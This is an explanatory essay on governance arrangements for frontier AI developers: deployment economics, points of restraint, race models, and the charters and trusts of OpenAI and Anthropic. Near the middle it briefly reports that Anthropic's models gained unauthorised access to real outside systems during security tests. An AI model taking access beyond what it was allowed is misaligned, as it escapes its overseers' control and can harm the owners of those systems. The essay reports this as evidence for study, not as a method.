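# Which governance structures sustain commercial AI deployment together with restraint

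## What does it mean to sustain both deployment and restraint?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few organisations, called developers, train these models. The best known are three American ones: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. China also has private and partly private developers. Developers sell access to businesses and the public, and some also warn about the dangers of what they sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), names cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control among these dangers, and argues that their size depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Governance covers society's choices and many of the developers' own, because it determines who may decide what a developer trains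 and sells, and who can stop it.

### How developers work and earn money

A developer starts with pretraining, a long computation in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Training and running the model both use compute, the industry's word for specialised chips, data centres and power.

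Anthropic's finances are unusually visible because the company published a prospectus in October 2026 before listing its shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that most of its revenue comes from customers who pay according to use. Anthropic measures use in tokens, which are small units of text, code or images, and also offers individuals monthly subscriptions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, the three companies also rent computing power to Anthropic and compete with it, and Amazon and Google are among its largest investors. OpenAI relies more on consumers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors ChatGPT had about 100 million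 paying customers, 8.5% of its weekly users, and that the company has begun to sell advertising.

An AI developer's bills are large and come due early. Compute and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. An amended filing put the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, against revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of the year (Mint, *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*). Amodei has said that misjudging the growth of demand by a single year could bankrupt the company. Anthropic owes many of the committed payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so a developer that holds back a finished model keeps paying for the chips that would have served it.

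### Where restraint can act

Restraint means delaying, limiting or stopping a model's training, release or use for safety reasons, and giving something up to do so. It can happen at five points in a model's life, and there was a case of each in 2026.

- **Training.** Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning the fit between the model's behaviour and human intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision.
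- **Internal use.** A developer can put a model to work in its own laboratory without ever selling it, including on the design of the next model. Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models in that way, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- **Release.** Anthropic at first kept Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from the general public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.
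- **Customer access.** In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved one customer at a time, as Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported.
- **Withdrawal.** Someone can also take a model away from people who already use it, as happened that same month when the US government directed a temporary suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the company disputed the need for it.

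What a restraint prevents depends on when it applies. If a developer trains a model but is blocked from releasing it, thieves may still get the weights, and the developer's own researchers still have access to them. Blocking training prevents both because the weights are never created. Controls on customers are the most targeted restraint, but they also cost money. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) cites an estimate from the company's prospectus that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies.

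### Three arrangements and five questions

In a firm-led arrangement, private firms own the models and make the final decisions on safety. In a state-led arrangement, a government owns the project or directs its main decisions. In a mixed arrangement, private firms develop and sell the models, but a public body or an outside overseer holds some power over the firms.

Ownership alone is a poor guide to which of these applies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that it matters more who has custody of the models, who holds release authority (the power to decide whether a model may be released, and to whom), who controls access and who has the final say over use. Well short of formally seizing a company, a government can demand reports, test models, attach conditions to their release, or claim priority on computing power. This gradual growth of control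 without a transfer of ownership is commonly called soft nationalisation, and the article judges that it is already under way in the United States. For China it prefers the term "state steering", because Beijing can direct private firms through licensing, procurement and the allocation of compute without owning them.

Five questions are used to classify a given case. Neither government had nationalised a leading developer as of The Cairo Review's mid-2026 assessment, so the state-led example in the table is invented.

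| | Firm-led | Mixed | State-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A government laboratory that sells access to its own model |
| Who owns the model? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The state |
| Who pays? | Customers and investors | Customers and investors | Taxpayers, plus any customers |
| Who holds release authority? | Anthropic's leadership | OpenAI, subject to approval of each customer | A minister |
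| Who checks? | Staff, and evaluators whom the company invites | Government officials | Another office of the same government |
| What happens to a checker who says no? | Anthropic decides whether to listen | The customer waits, as long as OpenAI honours the request | The minister backs the checker or overrules them |

The labels apply to decisions more than to companies. For example, OpenAI falls in the middle column for its decision about the first customers of GPT-5.6, even if nobody outside the company had a say in how it trained the model.

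*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an allied public-private partnership that comes close to the right-hand column. Governments would steer the most advanced chips to one American-led project, and private developers would join it instead of training frontier models on their own. The proposal does not ban private training but limits it through the supply of hardware. Such a project could count as state-led or mixed depending on who directs its main decisions, so ownership alone is not enough to classify governance structures.

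"Who pays?" is on the list because money brings influence that a company's legal documents may not show. Amazon and Google can pressure Anthropic because they invest in it, supply it and sell its models. A state that buys models for its military has leverage over the company that makes them, even if it owns no shares.

Proposals that look similar can differ in whether a regulator can block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework built around a compulsory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could ship if the evaluation was still unfinished at a set deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and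 tools to keep up. Under Amodei's proposal, by contrast, regulators could block commercial release, training or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable, as Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Employees are a looser check on a company, through their ability to object or leave. Anthropic's prospectus lists as a business risk that staff who joined for its safety mission may leave if they come to feel the company is not living up to it. The threat of leaving has some force where talent is scarce, but it does not give any individual employee the power to block a company's decisions.

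Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that, as of mid-2026, Washington had shown it could stop a model from spreading but had not established who should make that decision or on what evidence. It predicted that neither companies nor governments would accept the other's sole authority. If so, most cases will combine company and government authority, and the useful comparisons will be among different ways of combining them.

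### Testing for deployment

Commercial deployment means making a model available to paying customers or the public and keeping it available. Paying use is the easiest part to measure. Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025, and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and Anthropic $17 billion, though the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

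Revenue is a poor measure of breadth of access, because a developer could earn a great deal from a few banks and armies while everyone else went without. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, yet its five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue. OpenAI's figures imply nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing. Both companies meet any ordinary standard for broad access, but Mythos did not during its months of restricted access.

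Another measure is how many years a developer has sustained both deployment and restraint. ChatGPT had been available for four years on 30 November 2026. Nuclear operators and drug makers have kept hazardous products on sale for decades under various regimes, and no AI developer yet has a comparable record.

### Testing for restraint

A developer demonstrates restraint by giving up something it values. Safety policies, pledges and speeches count only as predictions that it will do so. To assess a claimed case, it helps to ask what the developer would otherwise have done, what it gave up, and whether outsiders can confirm either.

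Anthropic's training delay shows how hard these questions are to answer. Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects who would otherwise have worked on making models more capable or cheaper to run. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also kept selling, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence either way because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

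The delay probably happened, because the October prospectus had already told investors of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The delay therefore counts as an act, though outsiders cannot estimate its cost. The 14-day wait on internal use is so far closer to a promise, because Anthropic itself decides which research is forbidden and has named nobody to check that it follows the rule. Amodei's statement that the company would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely is purely a promise.

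The restraint test applies slightly differently to overseers, because when an agency blocks a model, the developer loses the sales. The agency risks a quarrel with a powerful company, blame for lost growth, and perhaps its budget. A regulator that has only stopped weak firms or products with little demand has not shown that it would stop a popular product. An agency that forbade every release would not succeed either, because it would prevent deployment entirely.

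### Durability

Restraint that holds in easy times may not hold under pressure, most importantly when a rival releases a competing model, money runs short, or a government objects.

Anthropic's delay has barely faced the first two pressures. The company announced it eleven days after a share listing that raised $81 billion, so it was not short of money. The delay runs into January 2027 at least, and a strong release from a competitor before then would be a proper test. The third pressure has a clearer example. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. One court ruled for the company and another, in a narrower case, ruled for the government, and both sides are appealing. Whatever the merits of its limits,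 Anthropic went to court when it could have dropped them, which is stronger evidence of restraint than published principles.

Public overseers face the same test from the other side, when ministers want growth or the armed forces want the product.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

AI has so short a history that any comparison of arrangements has to borrow from older industries, and the borrowing distorts.

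Governments have tended to keep weapons work and projects that are too risky or unprofitable for private owners, while firms take on work that customers will pay for. If state plants have more accidents, the cause may therefore be state management or the harder work. Accident records are also difficult to compare, because secretive operators report fewer of their accidents.

Disasters are also rare, which makes clean records uninformative. Suppose one arrangement produces a catastrophe once in 1,000 operator-years and another once in 200. Over 50 operator-years each, the expected numbers of catastrophes are 0.05 and 0.25, and the chance that neither arrangement produces one is e^(−0.3), or about 74%, in which case their records would look identical. The sample for frontier AI is smaller still, with roughly five developers over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, or 20 developer-years.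 Even with no catastrophe in that time, a standard 95% bound would exclude only rates above about 15% a year, and it would rest on the false assumption that today's models are no more dangerous than those of 2022.

Researchers can study near misses, which are more common than accidents. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. But a developer that reports many such incidents may be either more careless than its rivals or more candid.

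Successful restraint often leaves no trace, because few people write about products that were never built. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that surprisingly many promising technologies were delayed, abandoned or never built, although contemporaries thought them inevitable. This helps counter fatalism, but it is harder to tell how many of those cases were restraint, because a project that failed on cost looks much the same afterwards as one stopped out of caution.

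Finally, the older industries changed more slowly than AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated after nearly three months inside Anthropic that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A year-long safety review would be normal for a reactor but would outlast a frontier model's commercial life. Speed does help the overseer in one respect, because so few firms work at the frontier that monitoring them by law would not require a large new bureaucracy, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues. The older industries' procedures and timetables will transfer badly to AI, but their evidence on whether an overseer dares to refuse an operator, and what happens to the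 overseer afterwards, depends much less on the pace of the technology.

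## Why do competing developers find restraint costly?

A developer that delays a launch must keep paying its bills, and if it has rivals, it may also lose customers, who can often buy another model and may not come back. In a hypothetical game with two developers, the fear of losing customers can lead both to launch early even though both would rather wait.

### A game with two developers

Developers A and B have each finished a model and must either launch it now or delay it for a few months of testing. An untested launch has a 2% chance of causing 2,000 in harm (in any unit of money), so the expected harm is 40. The developer bears a tenth of this, or 4, through lawsuits and lost business, and the rest falls on other people. Testing removes the risk. If both delay, each loses 3 in postponed sales. If only one delays, it loses 10 because customers leave for its rival. The rival gains 7,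 or 3 after subtracting its share of the expected harm.

| | B launches | B delays |
|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | A −4, B −4 | A +3, B −10 |
| **A delays** | A −10, B +3 | A −3, B −3 |

If developer A expects developer B to launch, A loses 4 by launching and 10 by delaying. If A expects B to delay, A gains 3 by launching and loses 3 by delaying. Launching is better by 6 either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both launch and lose 4. If both had waited, each would have lost only 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither developer is reckless or misjudges the danger. A promise to wait does not solve it, because each developer is still better off by 6 if it breaks the promise.

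The developers lose little from this failure, just 1 each. Other people bear 72 in expected harm, 36 from each launch.

One remedy is to make developers bear more of the harm. If a developer bears a share *s*, its expected liability is 40*s*. Before liability, launching beats delaying by 10 whatever the rival does (0 against −10, or 7 against −3). Delaying is therefore better when 40*s* exceeds 10, that is, when the developer bears more than 25% of the harm.

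The alternative is a rule that binds both developers, which leaves only the two outcomes in which A and B act alike. Both prefer a payoff of −3 to one of −4. To enforce the rule, a regulator needs an expected penalty above 6 for an untested launch. If it catches only half of the violations, the fine has to exceed 12. A rule that binds A alone produces A's worst outcome, and B's untested launch still carries an expected harm of 40.

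### What the arithmetic leaves out

Nobody knows that the chance of harm is 2%, so each developer relies on its own estimate. A developer that puts the chance at 1% expects a liability of only 2, so it prefers a joint launch to a joint delay and has reason to oppose the common rule. A developer that puts the chance below 0.5% would launch even if it had to bear all the harm. Developers that honestly disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether they face a dilemma, and the least worried one will tend to launch first.

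Liability also stops deterring a company once the damages exceed what it can pay. A developer liable for a quarter of a 2,000 harm owes 500, but if it is worth only 400, it can lose no more than 400. At a 2% chance of the harm, its expected loss is at most 8, less than the 10 it gains by launching. A catastrophe could cost more than any company is worth, so a rule that applies before launch is more useful than a lawsuit afterwards.

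A rule is vulnerable to competition from abroad. Suppose a foreign developer keeps selling while A and B wait, so that each loses 5 instead of 3 by waiting. A and B would then prefer to launch together and lose 4 each. They could truthfully say that the rule hurts them, though the expected harm from their two launches would still be 80.

If buyers value testing enough that a tested model earns more than 6 in extra sales, each developer does better by waiting, even if its rival launches.

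### More teams, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' "enmity". At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

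Suppose no team knows its own capability or any rival's. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much skill counts relative to corner-cutting. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. These effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or greater enmity, and rises when skill counts for more.

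Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how capable each team is increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams also increases the danger in most cases, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Armstrong and colleagues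 recommend encouraging groups to merge, though a single project has its own problems.

The model assumes that the race happens once and the winner takes everything. This is its weakest assumption for today's industry, because developers have sold successive AI systems for four years and no launch has ended the competition.

### When the race continues

Developers that compete repeatedly can respond to their rivals' past choices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the leading model gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

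The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a rate that summarises the disaster risk of a permanent race. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a permanent race is unstable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. Either pattern can last between these limits, which are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. The limits are (1 − *g*)β apart, so the more a firm loses from its rival's progress, the wider the range of risks at which the two can stay in a race that both would prefer to leave.

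Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain in this model, which seems to contradict the 2013 result. In a one-off race, seeing a rival close behind tempts the leader to take risks, but in a continuing race, seeing a rival speed up also lets a firm retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation discourages cheating. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys an AI model, in part of the middle band firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Developers now use models internally before they sell them, so the continuing race is the better guide on this point, which supports disclosure.

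*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the two remedies from the launch game when a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. Three laboratories race through the period in which AI comes to automate AI research. Each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and each wants the commercial prize for arriving early. Gan took the pace and danger of an unrestrained race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate real risks.

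| Gan's scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | 75% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger its own research adds | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 12% |
| Common rule on research speed | 6% |

Making laboratories take into account the danger they create, much as full liability would, achieves far less in this scenario than a common rule because the prize still rewards speed. Gan also finds that auditing safety without limiting speed, as the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 does, would not slow the race. Even if every laboratory had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, partly because the laboratories would race faster.

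In Gan's scenario, too, the risk rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two laboratories to 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to do more harm than good. A firm that withdrew would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it may as well try to win. These results all depend on assuming a large reward for being early, and their agreement is weak evidence that the reward is that large.

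The models differ on how rivals respond when one firm shows restraint. In the launch game the rival launches anyway, so one firm's delay halves the expected harm from 80 to 40. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more hopeful finding by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors that if one company credibly commits to a safer pace, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is relative to what every survivor keeps. In that model's main scenario they slow down only partway, and one laboratory's restraint removes much less risk than a common rule does.

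Experiments with people offer some support for the idea that caution spreads. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had chosen it. They also tended to choose it more often when they were behind, although this effect was statistically fragile. Both patterns come from exploratory analysis after the experiment's registered predictions had failed.

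One of those predictions was that players would behave more safely if the maximum risk of a setback was 90% instead of 60%, but they did not. This result counts against the liability remedy, which relies on developers responding to the size of their own expected loss. However, companies with lawyers and insurers may respond more than individuals in an experiment.

### Can competition reward safety?

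Some people expect competition to produce a "race to the top", in which developers try to outdo each other on safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes how this could happen. Developers have reason to look for faults in rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. They also have reason to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Forethought does not claim to know whether these incentives outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

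Economic theory supports the argument under strict conditions. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, note that if buyers can judge quality and suppliers compete perfectly, private suppliers have exactly the right incentives, because every loss of quality lowers the price they can charge. Buyers can judge some kinds of AI safety. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its records, and it can test for leaks. But it gains little from a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, and it has no easy way to check that the model would refuse. Competition should therefore do more to protect customers than to protect everyone else.

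Anthropic's sales show that a developer can warn about its own technology and still grow fast, but its customers were also buying a capable model, so they may not have chosen it for its caution. To profit from restraint, a developer needs buyers who would choose a weaker or later model because it is safer.

### Why public ownership does not remove the problem

If competition for profit causes the problem, a government could take over the developers. Hart and colleagues explain what this would change by considering a service, such as a prison, whose quality a contract cannot fully specify. Whoever owns the facility decides whatever the contract leaves open. The manager can put effort into cutting costs, which damages quality, or into improving quality.

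If a change saves 10 but does damage worth 9, a private operator will make it, because the operator keeps the 10 and the public bears the damage. A public manager needs approval for the same change and can bargain for at most half of the net gain of 1. For an improvement worth 10, the private operator can negotiate a payment of 5. The public manager also gets at most 5, and less if the government can replace the manager and keep the idea. Private operators therefore cut costs too much, while public managers do too little to cut costs or make improvements.

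In the paper's notation, an extra unit of effort spent on cutting costs itself costs 1, saves *c′* and does *b′* of damage to quality. The social optimum is to stop cutting costs where *c′* − *b′* = 1. A private operator ignores the damage and stops where *c′* = 1. A public manager stops where (λ/2)(*c′* − *b′*) = 1, where λ is the fraction of the gains that the government would lose by replacing the manager. Public ownership is better if cost-cutting does nearly as much damage as it saves, and if either improvements matter little or public managers are as motivated as private ones to make them.

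A privately run immigration detention centre in New Jersey shows the danger. Its operator, Esmor, won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified what kinds of workers to hire, but Esmor was able to employ guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The government agency in charge had also failed to enforce the parts of the contract that Esmor plainly broke.

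Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers for weapons, because a buyer can write down how a weapon must perform and because innovation is so valuable. Frontier AI has features of both cases. A government can require a developer to run a named test, but it can hardly specify how hard the developer must look for dangers that nobody has thought of. Innovation, including innovation in safety, matters as much as it does for weapons. The theory therefore does not settle who should own the developers. Regulation has the same problem, since Hart and colleagues treat a regulatory policy as another incomplete contract.

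Their basic model also assumes that the government wants what society wants. Without that assumption, corrupt politicians privatise too much in return for bribes, and politicians who reward supporters with public jobs privatise too little. A minister who wants an AI model before an election or a war may accept damage to safety, just as a private owner would. Accident records are needed to judge whether state-owned operators are more careful in practice. State ownership also doesn't rule out competition, since two state laboratories can compete for the same budget.

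Governments also compete with each other. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. If A and B in the launch game are governments, the loss of 10 for delaying alone represents lost military or economic position. The payoffs can stay the same, but the remedies are harder to apply. No court can reliably make a government pay a quarter of the harm it causes abroad, and no authority can bind two great powers without their consent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is difficult beyond the reach of a sovereign state.

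Restraint between governments is still possible if each fears the technology enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that either pause completely or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Such models simplify heavily. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical players and concedes that private firms and smaller states may be racing too. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. If so, state ownership could make restraint harder, because a government laboratory that never sells its models can hide its progress longer than a company that must sell its models.

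## Can a company's charter or ownership bind it to restraint?

A developer might restrain itself if the people who control it cared enough about harm to others. In the launch game, a developer that counted more than a quarter of the harm from an untested launch would test first, whatever its rival did. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to build that concern into their legal structures by giving some control to people with a duty to a public purpose. That duty is hard to enforce when it becomes expensive.

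### Five devices and who can enforce them

A nonprofit has no shareholders and must use what it owns for its stated purpose. If it can appoint and remove a company's directors, it can replace managers who drift from that purpose. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities and can sue a nonprofit that abandons its purpose, but customers and the wider public usually cannot.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, only stockholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The stockholders will probably lose if the directors were informed, had no personal stake and reached a decision that a sensible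 person could approve. This law therefore does more to permit restraint than to require it. It protects directors who delay a product from shareholders who wanted the sales, but people harmed by a rushed launch cannot sue under it.

Shares with extra votes let founders sell most of a company and still control it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's shares with such arrangements elsewhere, including at the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors. Extra votes protect whatever their holders want, which may be growth or caution. A company can instead let a trust with no claim on the profits elect directors. The trustees then have no financial reason to favour a launch, but they also lose nothing if they neglect their job.

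A board safety committee is a group of directors who review the company's safety decisions. Some committees can only advise, while others can block a product. A board can normally dissolve its committee unless the charter or an agreement with an outsider protects it. Committee members and trustees depend on managers for much of what they know about a model.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

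OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit board's control. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

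OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. If they had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few employees. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares.

The crisis suggests that directors need the cooperation of staff and investors to make a decision last, even if the charter doesn't require it. It is poor evidence of what would happen if directors blocked a dangerous model, because an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Employees who would not accept the loss of their chief executive might accept a three-month delay, especially if the directors explained the danger.

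### What the OpenAI Foundation kept

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that this protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

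The memorandum also authorizes the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to demand changes to safety procedures and to halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general secured a further condition that, on safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and disregard stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual duty to balance the two. Directors who obeyed this condition would test first in the launch game.

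In practice, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a designated substitute decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee has to learn of the danger in time and overrule a decision that management has already made.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where, in Aprill's words, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

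The foundation has its own conflict of interest, because its stake gains $26 billion for every $100 billion added to OpenAI's value. Even a director with no shares could reason that a launch would pay for a lot of charity. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the committee handles such pressures, because the law requires OpenAI to publish little about its governance.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

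Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Neither the trust's share nor the founders' carries any right to profits.

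The founders hold their special share through a company in which each of the seven has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of them can therefore decide how to cast 50.1% of the votes, enough to outvote public investors, although the seven together own only about an eighth of Anthropic's ordinary shares.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It can only choose directors, who might then dismiss him or block a model's release. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to refer release decisions to the board.

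Accounts of the trust's power over particular decisions differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter before the listing, loops found that the trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trust could then ask its directors to prevent them. The loops account is safer to rely on because it rests on a closer reading of the charter, although the trust agreement was still secret when it was written.

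The trust's indirect power depends on having chosen a majority of the directors, and the trustees gave up that majority by leaving a seat empty. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had still not replaced him in early October. Of the six remaining directors, the trust had chosen three. If those three had voted to hold back a model and the other three had voted to release it, Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie.

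### Who can change Anthropic's controls?

Before the listing, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. The listing added a special class of shares for employees, with votes on a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, reads the filing closely and concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

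This gives legal form to what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff and the chief executive defeated the board. It also gives employees a way to protect the trust, because the founders need their support. Many employees joined for the company's safety mission, but they also own shares, which would lose value if the company held back a profitable model. Nobody can know which motive would matter more to them until such a vote takes place.

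The founders' control can also expire. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days. When the transition ends, Anthropic cancels the special shares of both founders and employees without payment. At least five of the seven founders would have to leave to trigger this, and the change would then take about 18 months. After that, the trust would have no comparable rival for control.

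Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its choice of directors supports his view. They include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. They have run large organisations, and Narasimhan knows an industry in which regulators often refuse products. But they would need specialist advice to challenge Anthropic's researchers on whether a model is safe.

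The trustees' independence is also hard to judge. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees elect their successors. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
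|---|---|---|
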